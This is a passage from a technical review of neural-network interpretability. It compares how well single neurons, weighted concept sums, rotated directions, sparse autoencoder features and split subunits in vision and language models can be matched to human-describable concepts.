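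Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than all the others by some margin. Both assumptions are in doubt for a neuron that seems to match nothing.

Sampling error should make little difference to a layer's average IoU, because errors for different neurons partly cancel out. But choosing the highest-scoring label for each neuron can raise the average. Broden's concepts can form about 15 billion three-concept formulas, and part of the best formula's score may come from chance features of the images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing labels on images that weren't used to choose them.

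### No concept, or none yet tried?

With the most clearly justified corrections, ResNet-18's average IoU is still only around 0.1 for the strongest activations. The longer list of concepts makes the largest difference, but the formulas still cover only about a fifth of the highest activation range. None of these studies corrected for the coarse activation map, which could explain part of the remaining gap. But a small shift in position would not explain why a label covers so little of a large active area.

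An optimal search can show that no formula of up to three concepts from a particular list reaches an IoU of 0.04. That rules out far more than a failed beam search does, but only for that list and length. With no limit on length, some formula would fit almost any neuron, so "matches no human concept" can only mean that no reasonably short description fits.

Finding one good label is enough to show that a concept was missing, as with the shop windows. Failing to find one can't prove that no concept fits the neuron, but some failures are more informative than others. If a neuron's bootstrap labels are "cradle", "bus" and "fire escape", someone can look for what these have in common and test it. A missing concept becomes less likely if the labels have nothing in common and people see no pattern in the images either.

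Researchers can also test whether a limited vocabulary causes the mismatch by adding concepts to the list. If scores stop rising, the vocabulary is less likely to be the cause. For the strongest activations, scores were still rising when the list grew from 150 concepts to 847, so some neurons that now seem unmatched may match a concept that isn't on the list yet. For weaker activations, the longer list made no difference. Either these activations depend on properties that neither list contains, such as patterns, or no short description fits them.

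## Can a neuron's whole range be described in words?

Labelling each activation range separately produces several formulas per neuron, which are hard to read together. In the 2024 study that measured Top Impact, Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing the whole range with one weighted list of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Concepts with large weights account for strong activations and concepts with small weights for weaker ones, so the range doesn't have to be divided.

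### Building a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng start with a table with a row for each concept and a column for each image. Each entry is the probability that the image shows the concept. In one version, the entries come from ImageNet's class labels and broader categories such as "bird", so each is either 0 or 1. In the other, a model called SigLIP, trained on images and captions, estimates the probabilities for about 8,400 concepts. SigLIP scores each concept separately, which suits photographs that show several things.

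The next step is to find weights that turn these probabilities into the neuron's activation:

a(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

Here a(x) is the average of the neuron's activation map on image *x*, P(cᵢ|x) is the table's entry for concept cᵢ, and w₀ is the predicted activation when none of the concepts is present. If p(x) stands for the right-hand side, the first fit minimises

Σₓ [a(x) − p(x)]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

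The first sum covers all the images used for fitting, so weak activations count as well as strong ones. The second penalises weights, which pushes most of them to zero. (The full penalty also includes a very small term for squared weights.)

The penalty alone didn't reliably produce lists of about five concepts, so Oikarinen and Weng build the final list greedily, one concept at a time. At each step they refit the formula with each of the ten unused concepts that have the largest weights, and keep the best. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the formula's correlation with the neuron's activations on separate images by at least 0.02. The SigLIP version uses an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron for the last stage of ResNet-50. Because the search begins with the largest positive weights, it tends to miss concepts that lower a neuron's activation.

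For one ResNet-50 neuron, the version based on ImageNet labels gives

0.47 + 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument

The formula predicts an activation of 2.92 for a lobster, 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for a picture with neither. CLIP-Dissect labels the same neuron "lobster", which leaves out the instruments. But the formula also underestimates the neuron's peak. It can't predict more than 4.22, even for a picture with both, while the strongest images produce activations above 5.9. Because the labels are yes-or-no, every lobster gets the same prediction, even though most lobsters activate the neuron less than the best examples do.

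### Snow, dogs and birds

To check such formulas against a neuron's whole range, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into eight equal steps and plotted the categories of the images in each step. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Its formula begins with snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). Methods that use only the most strongly activating images miss the response to dog-like animals.

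The dogs may not be a separate concept, though. ImageNet contains huskies and dog sleds, so the network could have learned to associate dogs with snow. The chart can't settle this because it shows each image's category but not its background. Measuring the neuron's response to dogs indoors would be a better test.

Neuron 140 responds to birds across its range, but the kind of bird varies with the strength of the response. "Bird" is therefore a correct but incomplete label, much like "street" for the ResNet-18 neuron that responds to streets at every strength.

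The vocabulary can also affect whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated things. With ImageNet's labels, one neuron's formula includes coral reefs, fish and digital clocks. With the larger vocabulary, the formula includes "fluorescent", "darkness", "aquarium" and "digital clock", which suggests the neuron may respond to things that glow in the dark.

### Predicting activations from the description

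A description of the whole range should let someone who has never seen the neuron's activations predict them. Oikarinen and Weng test this by simulation, a method they adapted from work on language models. A second model receives only the description and a new image, and estimates how likely each concept is to be present. Putting these estimates into the formula gives a predicted activation. For ImageNet, they did this on 10,000 images they hadn't used to build the formulas.

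They chose a different SigLIP model as the simulator, because a model that checks its own descriptions could repeat the same errors and still get a high score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead uses one language model, Gemma4-12b, both to explain features of a vision model and to simulate them.

The main score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. If ŝ(x) and â(x) are the two values after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then over *n* images

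ρ = (1/n) Σₓ ŝ(x) â(x)

These are the average correlations for neurons near the end of each network:

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, dataset labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
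| ViT-L/32, objects | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction can account for. In ResNet-50, that share is about 4% for a CLIP-Dissect label and about 14% for a weighted sum, so even the weighted sum leaves roughly 85% of the variation unexplained.

The other score comes from the replacement test described earlier, which puts the predicted activation in place of the real one:

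α = 1 − Σₓ |L_pred(x) − L(x)| / Σₓ |L_mean(x) − L(x)|

L is the network's normal loss on an image, L_pred is its loss with the predicted activation, and L_mean is its loss with the neuron's average activation. Weighted sums scored only 0.07 on this test.

The low replacement score is consistent with a correlation of 0.38, even though it looks much worse. A prediction with correlation ρ reduces the typical error to √(1 − ρ²) of the error from always predicting the average. If the loss changes in proportion to the error, α should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.377, this gives 0.074, and the measured value was 0.073. For the version based on dataset labels, it gives 0.044, and the measured value was 0.043. The low score is therefore not a separate failure of the descriptions.

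### Why so much stays unexplained

Oikarinen and Weng consider three reasons for the low scores: the neurons may have no simple explanation, the descriptions may be poor, or the simulator may be poor. They suspect that much of the problem lies with the neurons.

Replacing the simulator with an older CLIP model lowered the correlation for ResNet-50 from 0.38 to 0.30, so a simulator better than the original might raise it. Changing the vocabulary made less difference. The correlation was 0.34 with ImageNet's 1,000 class names, 0.38 with the usual 8,400 concepts, and 0.36 with 20,000 common English words.

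Even a perfect list of concepts can have a low correlation. Take the imaginary neuron used earlier to show why top images mislead, which responds strongly to a rare concept A and half as strongly to a commoner concept B. A simulator that always recognised both concepts would get these correlations:

| Description | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.18 | 3% |
| B only | 0.41 | 17% |
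| Both, with the right weights | 0.45 | 20% |

The best description in terms of A and B leaves 80% of the variation in the neuron's activation unexplained, because most of that variation comes from small differences among images that show neither. A label for the concept that activates the neuron most strongly explains much less of the variation than a label for the more common concept that activates it half as strongly.

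A real neuron's activation also varies among images of the same concept, since a nearby windmill raises the average of the activation map more than a distant one. A list of concepts that are either present or absent cannot capture that difference.

Some neurons in the feed-forward layers of ViT-B/16, however, had correlations above 0.9. The average for these layers is much lower, partly because other neurons are hard to describe. About 5% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer hardly activate on any image.

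### Scores that reward half an answer

Many studies score descriptions in ways that can't show whether a description covers everything a neuron responds to. Two sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues test whether a score falls when a description becomes too narrow or too broad. Correlation is one of the few scores that passed both. The team treats a single label for a polysemantic neuron as a description that is too narrow.

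A common alternative is to generate pictures of a concept and calculate the chance that one of them activates the neuron more than a random picture does. This is a version of AUC. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 50 dogs and 50 cats out of 50,000 images, and inactive on everything else. The AUC is 0.999 for "dog" and 1 for "dog or cat", so leaving out half of what the neuron responds to barely lowers the score. The correlation falls much more, from 1 for "dog or cat" to 0.71 for "dog".

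Correlation can fail too if the test images are a poor sample. Some language-model studies draw half of their test examples from a neuron's strongest activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation then often fails to detect overly broad descriptions.

Zaigrajew and colleagues search for the concept that activates a neuron most. They report an average AUC of 0.95 for their labels, but an average correlation with activations over whole datasets of only about 0.05. The correlation depends on the set-up, and CLIP-Dissect's for ResNet-50 is 0.03 in their test but 0.19 in Oikarinen and Weng's. Still, a label can do very well on AUC and predict very little of a neuron's behaviour. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the sanity checks, and that their search may find only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts.

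Human judgements can also cover a neuron's whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked online workers which images showed the concept in a label, then correlated the answers with the neuron's activations. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per description. They cut this to $0.72 by choosing 90 informative images per description and correcting for the workers' mistakes, which affected about 13% of answers.

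The researchers compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, allowing each method one concept per neuron. The weighted-sum method came first in both networks, and two newer methods that use language models to write labels did no better than CLIP-Dissect on average. The researchers think the weighted sum did best because it was the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range. In ResNet-50, though, its lead was small when they used the workers' answers alone (0.18 compared with 0.16 for the next best). The lead was larger when they combined those answers with SigLIP's estimates, which may favour the weighted sum because it also uses SigLIP.

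### Several descriptions for one neuron

Some recent methods for language models produce several descriptions of each neuron. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have a language model describe each group. The descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

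For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions of each neuron had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes only one. But with five attempts, one is likely to score well by luck. When Kopf and colleagues grouped random sentences instead, the best of the five still averaged 0.68. Measured against that score, PRISM's improvement is smaller but real. The average over all five PRISM descriptions was 0.65, about the same as for the older method's single description.

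Kopf and colleagues also tried the method on other parts of the range. Descriptions of the top quarter of activations scored 0.85, and descriptions of the bottom quarter scored 0.69, about the same as for random sentences. The score rewards descriptions whose example texts activate the neuron more than ordinary text does, so a correct description of what barely activates a neuron should score badly. The low score is therefore little evidence about whether weak activations have a recognisable meaning, though it fits Ji and colleagues' expectation that low activations give ambiguous results.

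*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. A language model explains the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, splits the explanation into separate conditions and groups the similar ones. It then rewrites one description per group over several rounds, using how well each version predicts activations as a guide. Across three language models, neurons received between 2.2 and 5.5 descriptions on average.

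Rewriting the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. Some of that gain may come from selection, since the method keeps the best of up to 40 new versions. The number of descriptions also overstates how many meanings a neuron has. One Llama neuron, for example, has three descriptions, each broader than the last: the town name "Rolla", names of towns known for an institution or event, and names of towns anywhere in the world.

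Both methods start from a neuron's strongest activations, so they can reveal several meanings among those but not a different meaning at weaker activations. For a vision neuron like 136, they would probably produce several descriptions of snow and skiing, and none of dogs.

### When is a description too long?

Yan and colleagues point out that choosing an explanation closely resembles training a model, so it carries the same risk of overfitting. Testing on new images guards against this, but a formula with a thousand concepts might pass that test and still be useless to a person, so researchers have to weigh accuracy against length.

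For the last stage of ResNet-50, enough results exist to compare the two. All of these correlations come from the same kind of simulation test, some from Oikarinen and Weng and the rest from the crowd-sourcing study:

| Description | Concepts per neuron | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.24 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 0.35 |
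| Weighted sum | 5 | 0.38 |
| Formula for the strongest activations | 3 | 0.14 |
| Five ranges, one concept each | 5 | 0.10 |
| Five ranges, three concepts each | 15 | 0.15 |

Choosing a concept to fit the whole range raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.24 without making the description longer. In a weighted sum of concepts, the first explains about 6% of the variation, the next three together add about 7 percentage points, and the fifth adds less than 2. This suggests that lists much longer than five concepts would describe the average neuron only slightly more accurately.

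La Rosa and colleagues' clustered explanations use fifteen concepts but do worse than a single CLIP-Dissect label. Oikarinen and Weng had already objected that so many concepts, with such complicated interactions, are hard to understand, and that weighted sums could be about as complete with far fewer. The table supports this objection less than it seems to, because the comparison is unfair to clustered explanations in two ways. First, the explanations draw their concepts from Broden, which lacks many of the animal species that matter to an ImageNet network. Second, the test predicts a neuron's activation by multiplying the midpoint of each range by the probability that the range's formula is true, then adding the results. If the midpoints are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, an image that fits all five formulas gets a prediction of 25, which is more than the neuron can produce.

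A separate label for each range also describes what a given value usually means, which a weighted sum does not. When the crustacean neuron is at 1.8, for example, the image could show a wind instrument, for which the formula predicts 1.77, but it could also show a small lobster or something the formula leaves out. Finding the most likely explanation requires looking at the images that produce values near 1.8, and a range label describes those images. Such labels could be much shorter than fifteen concepts if researchers dropped the default labels for ranges near zero and merged neighbouring ranges with the same meaning.

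It is still unclear how long a description can be before people stop understanding it. The crowd-sourcing study tested only single concepts, partly because longer descriptions would have needed a separate set of answers for each concept. A direct test would be to give people a five-concept formula and a new photograph, and ask them how strongly the neuron responds to it.

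## Are other directions in a layer easier to match than neurons?

A layer can represent a concept clearly without having a single neuron for it, because the next layer can use a direction as easily as a single neuron. A neuron that lies between the directions for windmills and closets will match neither concept well, even though both are easy to find in the layer.

Early evidence suggested that neurons were no easier to match to concepts than other directions. In 2013, Szegedy and others compared the images that most strongly activated individual neurons in a high layer with those that most strongly activated random combinations of the same neurons. Both sets of images had recognisable themes, and they concluded that there was no distinction between individual neurons and random combinations. If they were right, the names people give to neurons are arbitrary, because people could name any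 other set of directions just as well.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They replaced its 256 neurons with 256 random directions, all perpendicular to one another. At each position in the activation map, the new values are

r = Qx

where *x* is the list of 256 activations and Q is a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, since applying it in reverse recovers *x*. The team then ran Network Dissection on the new values as if they were neurons.

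The full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with at least one match by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost a large share of their matches.

The rotated layer was just as useful for recognising scenes. When the team retrained the layers above it, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. A network can therefore work equally well whether or not its neurons match concepts.

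The rotation test also suggests why Szegedy and others saw no difference. The few images that most activate a direction can look consistent even when the direction matches a concept poorly. For the concept "head", the top images for a random combination looked consistent, but the combination's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best neuron's.

Random directions are a weak comparison, though. In a layer with 256 neurons, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given concept's direction is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. A concept that produces a value of 10 along its own direction adds only about 0.6 along the random one, mixed with similar amounts from everything else in the image. The chance that a random direction lies within 60° of a given concept's direction is less than one in a trillion. The rotation test therefore shows that neurons match concepts much better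 than random directions do, but it would have missed any directions that match better still.

### Searching for each concept's best direction

Network Dissection finds the concept that best matches each neuron. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from the concepts instead. For each concept, they compared the best single neuron with the best weighted combination of neurons, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

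To locate a concept in an image, they calculated a score at each position *p*:

score(p) = Σₖ wₖ mₖ(p)

Here mₖ(p) is 1 if the activation of neuron *k* at position p is in that neuron's top 0.5%, and 0 otherwise. The weights wₖ are learned from annotated images. The position counts as showing the concept if the score is above zero. Suppose one neuron is active on cats and cars, and another only on cars. With weights of 1 and −2, the score is 1 on a cat and −1 on a car, so the combination detects cats but not cars, which neither neuron does alone.

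On images that Fong and Vedaldi had not used to learn the weights, combinations of neurons did better on average than single neurons, and up to four times as well even for simple concepts such as colours. Combinations located materials and parts best with 8 neurons, objects with 16 and colours with 128. For judging whether a concept was present in an image, scenes needed about 15 neurons, and performance on most other kinds of concept stopped improving by about 50.

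This is consistent with the rotation test. Broden has more than four times as many concepts as the layer has neurons, so most concepts could not have had a neuron of their own. Starting from the concepts includes all the ones that Network Dissection never assigns to a neuron.

The combinations also had an advantage, because the annotations were used to fit as many as 256 weights for each combination but only to select a single best neuron. A combination that matches a concept well shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses that combination. Fong and Vedaldi also calculated IoU only on images that contain the concept, so their scores don't penalise false alarms on other images and can't be compared with the usual 0.04 cut-off.

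### Directions learned without labels

It would be fairer to compare neurons with directions found without concept labels, since neurons are also learned without them. Klindt and colleagues found such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images. They used K-means to group images that activated the layer's 256 neurons in similar proportions, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. For each direction and each neuron, they then measured how similar the five most activating images were to one another.

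The K-means directions scored higher than both the neurons and the directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. The team also split the neurons into more and less interpretable halves and ran K-means on each. The two halves produced equally interpretable directions, so neurons that make little sense individually can still carry recognisable information together.

The measure somewhat favours K-means, because grouping images by their activations tends to find directions whose top images look alike. Studies with people avoid this problem. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found that people could interpret features learned from a whole layer more easily than neurons, especially in the deepest layers. The study, published in a journal as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), also found that testing only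 neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others. It used a forced choice similar to the one in the earlier human studies, so people may have reached some answers by elimination, for both neurons and features.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learned two directions for each concept, one for how the concept changes the layer and one for detecting it. These can differ when concepts overlap. Suppose a windmill changes two neurons by (1, 0) for each unit of strength, and a closet changes them by (0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 10, the first neuron has the value 10 for the windmill and 6 for the closet. Reading the layer along (1, −0.75) still gives 10 for the windmill but gives 6 − 0.75 × 8 = 0 for the closet, which removes the first neuron's weaker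 response to the closet.

Their method learns detectors from unlabelled images, aiming for each patch to activate only a few of them and for a clear boundary between active and inactive patches. It also uses the network's predictions, which should be uncertain wherever all the detectors' outputs are uncertain. Network Dissection names the detectors only after training.

These results are for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Precision is the share of a detector's selected patches that show the concept in its label. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and NMF rewrites activations as sums of non-negative parts. The two versions of the direction pairs differ in how they use the network's predictions.

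| Directions | Number tested | Matched (IoU above 0.04) | Different concepts | Precision | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 512 | 414 | 204 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| PCA | 512 | 180 | 63 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 448 | 372 | 194 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Direction pairs, first version | 512 | 407 | 264 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Direction pairs, second version | 512 | 407 | 269 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The learned directions produce no more matches than the neurons (407 compared with 414), but they duplicate concepts less often and fit their labels more closely. The second version covers 65 more concepts than the neurons do, an increase of almost a third. Both neurons and learned directions detect only about a fifth of the patches that show a given concept.

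The 414 matched neurons are 81% of the layer, a larger share than in the counts from other studies. But 269 of them are labelled with scenes, and Broden applies scene labels to whole images, so a neuron labelled "kitchen" may respond to something in kitchens that the label doesn't identify.

The learned directions also had clearly higher precision than neurons in three of the other four networks that Doumanoglou and colleagues tested. In the fourth, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the difference was small (0.61 to 0.62 for the directions, compared with 0.58 for neurons).

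Directions that match concepts better don't necessarily affect the network more. In ResNet-18, moving activations along the learned directions changed the predictions less than moving them along the neurons did, and moving them along the PCA directions changed the predictions most. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts influences more classes than one that represents a single concept. This may help explain a conflicting result for AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that PCA directions reflected the network's function more completely than neurons did, which fits their large effect in ResNet-18. But it also found the PCA directions easier to interpret than neurons, whereas in ResNet-18 they matched concepts far worse.

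### How sparse autoencoders find directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues learned at most as many directions as there were neurons. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, no set of detecting directions can remove all the overlap between them. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by learning many more features than there are neurons and allowing only a few to be active at once. One common version calculates

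z = TopK(E(x − b)), x′ = Dz + b

Here *x* is the list of activations at one patch, and E has one row of weights for each feature. TopK keeps the *K* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. D then rebuilds the activations from the remaining features, and *b* is a constant offset. Training adjusts E, D and *b* to make x′ as close to *x* as possible. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

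The earlier example of five features in two neurons, arranged as a pentagon, shows why the zeros matter. When the first feature has the value 10, reading the layer along the five directions gives 10, 3.1, −8.1, −8.1 and 3.1. If *K* is 1, TopK keeps the 10 and sets the other values to zero, including the two values of 3.1 that came from the overlap between directions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the final layers of six vision transformers. Most of these layers had 768 neurons, and for a layer of that size the autoencoder learned 7,680 features and kept 38 active per patch. The average feature was therefore active on about 0.5% of patches, which is the same share of a neuron's activations that Network Dissection matches against concepts.

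They then tested whether people could understand the features. For 559 varied images, they picked the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction. A participant saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps of where the feature was active. The participant then did either the clicking task or the description task.

A click scored 100 at the strongest point of the heatmap, 50 at a point of average strength and 0 at the weakest. The team calls this score localisability. They also measured how closely people's descriptions of the same feature matched, on a scale where 1 means identical.

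| Model | Trained on | Localisability | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

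The last four are foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images for use in many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were.

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher on localisability (correlation 0.91). Chance doesn't explain this, because features with small active areas are harder to locate by luck. If 70% of a heatmap lies below its average, random clicks would score about 40 rather than 50. The study covered only six models, so it can't establish much about causes. A model's performance on standard tasks had no statistically significant relation to its scores, but even a correlation of −0.77 did not reach significance.

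In this study, features learned from a layer were easier to understand in some models than in others. The study didn't test neurons, so it doesn't show whether the features are easier to understand than neurons.

### Splitting one neuron into several

Another approach keeps the neurons but separates the different causes of their activations. *PURE*, which split a neuron that responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, leaves the network unchanged, so researchers can use its "virtual" neurons for analysis but can't switch them on and off. DUNE, the 2026 method by Bağcı and colleagues, builds the separate neurons into the network.

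For each patch that strongly activates a neuron, DUNE multiplies every incoming activation by its weight to find how much that input contributed. It scales the resulting vectors of contributions to the same length before grouping them, so that the groups depend on which inputs were involved and not on how strong they were. It then divides the neuron's weights between new neurons, called subunits. The weight of an input that matters mainly to one group goes to that group's subunit, and the weights of shared inputs are split equally.

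Suppose a neuron's activation is

2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × brown

Dogs activate the neuron through fur and brown, and violins through strings and brown. DUNE would create a dog subunit, 2 × fur + 0.5 × brown, and a violin subunit, 3 × strings + 0.5 × brown. For a dog with fur at 4 and brown at 2, the dog subunit has the value 9 and the violin subunit has the value 1, which add up to the original neuron's value of 10. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input as before, but the violin subunit still responds weakly to the dog.

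Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the outputs of the last feed-forward block of DINOv2. Coherence measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a unit are to each other. The correlation comes from Oikarinen and Weng's simulation test, with one concept per unit. Accuracy is the network's ImageNet accuracy when it uses each method's version of the layer.

| Units | Coherence | Correlation | Accuracy |
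|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 36 | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, original type | 19 | 0.11 | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder, JumpReLU type | 23 | 0.08 | 84.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK type | 48 | 0.27 | 82.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, Archetypal type | 52 | 0.33 | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 65 | 0.34 | 84.3% |

Features from two of the sparse autoencoders were no easier to match than neurons. The JumpReLU type reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its features had a lower correlation than the neurons. So the result depends heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder, and accurate reconstruction does not guarantee recognisable features.

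The neurons may also be at a disadvantage in this layer because no activation function acts on the block's outputs individually. Inside the block, an activation function does act on each neuron individually, so the large improvement over neurons might be smaller there.

DUNE splits each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept. It also starts from a neuron's strongest activations, so it might not find a subunit for a concept that activates the neuron only weakly, such as dogs for Oikarinen and Weng's snow neuron.

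### Learned features that copy neurons

Recent work on language models suggests that some learned features copy neurons rather than replace them. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has one direction for reading a layer's input and another for writing to its output. They counted a feature as a copy of a neuron if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's corresponding directions.

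In a late layer of Gemma 3 1B, copies made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but accounted for 57.9% of the times that any feature was active. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. Copies were rarer in early layers, perhaps because neurons there respond to more unrelated things.

The copies were also the most reliable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points and checked which features appeared in both. With about a million features, roughly 91% of the copies reappeared, compared with about 1% of the others. A feature that depends on the random starting point is weak evidence for a concept in the network, even if its top examples are easy to recognise.

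Some transcoder features match concepts that single neurons don't. For common two-word phrases such as "social security", the top example of the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the top example of the best neuron almost never did. Gemma had no neuron just for "red", but a transcoder combined a few mixed neurons into a clean feature for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are still unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

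These results may not carry over to the vision studies. The transcoders copied neurons inside feed-forward blocks, while Colin and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues trained their autoencoders on outputs, where concepts are less likely to line up with neurons. Running the same check inside the feed-forward blocks of a vision transformer would show whether learned features copy neurons there too.

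### Do learned features keep their meaning at weak activations?

Learned directions also become harder to predict below their strongest activations. Klindt and colleagues ran an automated version of the two-image test with less and less extreme images. Accuracy fell for both the neurons and the K-means directions, but it stayed higher for the directions at every level. Their lead was largest when the test measured similarity by colour and smallest when it measured similarity by object category, so it may reflect simple properties more than objects.

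The DINOv2 results also include weak activations, because the simulation test covers all images. Bağcı and colleagues had expected DUNE to do badly on this test because it keeps weak activations that a TopK autoencoder sets to zero, but it came out slightly ahead. Even for the best units, though, a correlation of 0.34 means that a single concept explains only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activations, compared with 1% for the neurons. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the errors are at weak or strong activations.

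Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons, or two transcoder features, and asked it to decide which of the two a new excerpt belonged to. When the ten excerpts were those with the highest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts instead came from ten equal parts of the activation range, neurons scored noticeably lower than transcoder features.

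Even the activations in the lower part of this test's range were fairly strong, because Shabalin and Piotrowski had already discarded every neuron that was not among the most active for a given token. The test therefore didn't cover activations near zero. It was also a forced choice, so it can't show that a neuron or feature has only one meaning.

Part of the features' advantage may come from having fewer weak activations to explain. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature that copied a neuron was active only about a third as often as that neuron. If a feature closely follows a neuron but stays at zero for most of the neuron's weaker activations, it will look cleaner across its range without representing a different concept. Other features, or the part of the layer that the transcoder fails to reproduce, would still have to account for those weaker activations.

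Researchers could test directly whether sparse-autoencoder features in vision models keep their meaning at weaker activations better than neurons do. They could label different ranges of a feature's non-zero activations separately, as La Rosa and colleagues did for neurons, and check whether the labels for the middle ranges match the label at the peak more often than they do for neurons. To rule out an advantage that comes only from the feature's zeros, they could apply the same cut-off to the neurons, so that each neuron is active on as few patches as the feature.
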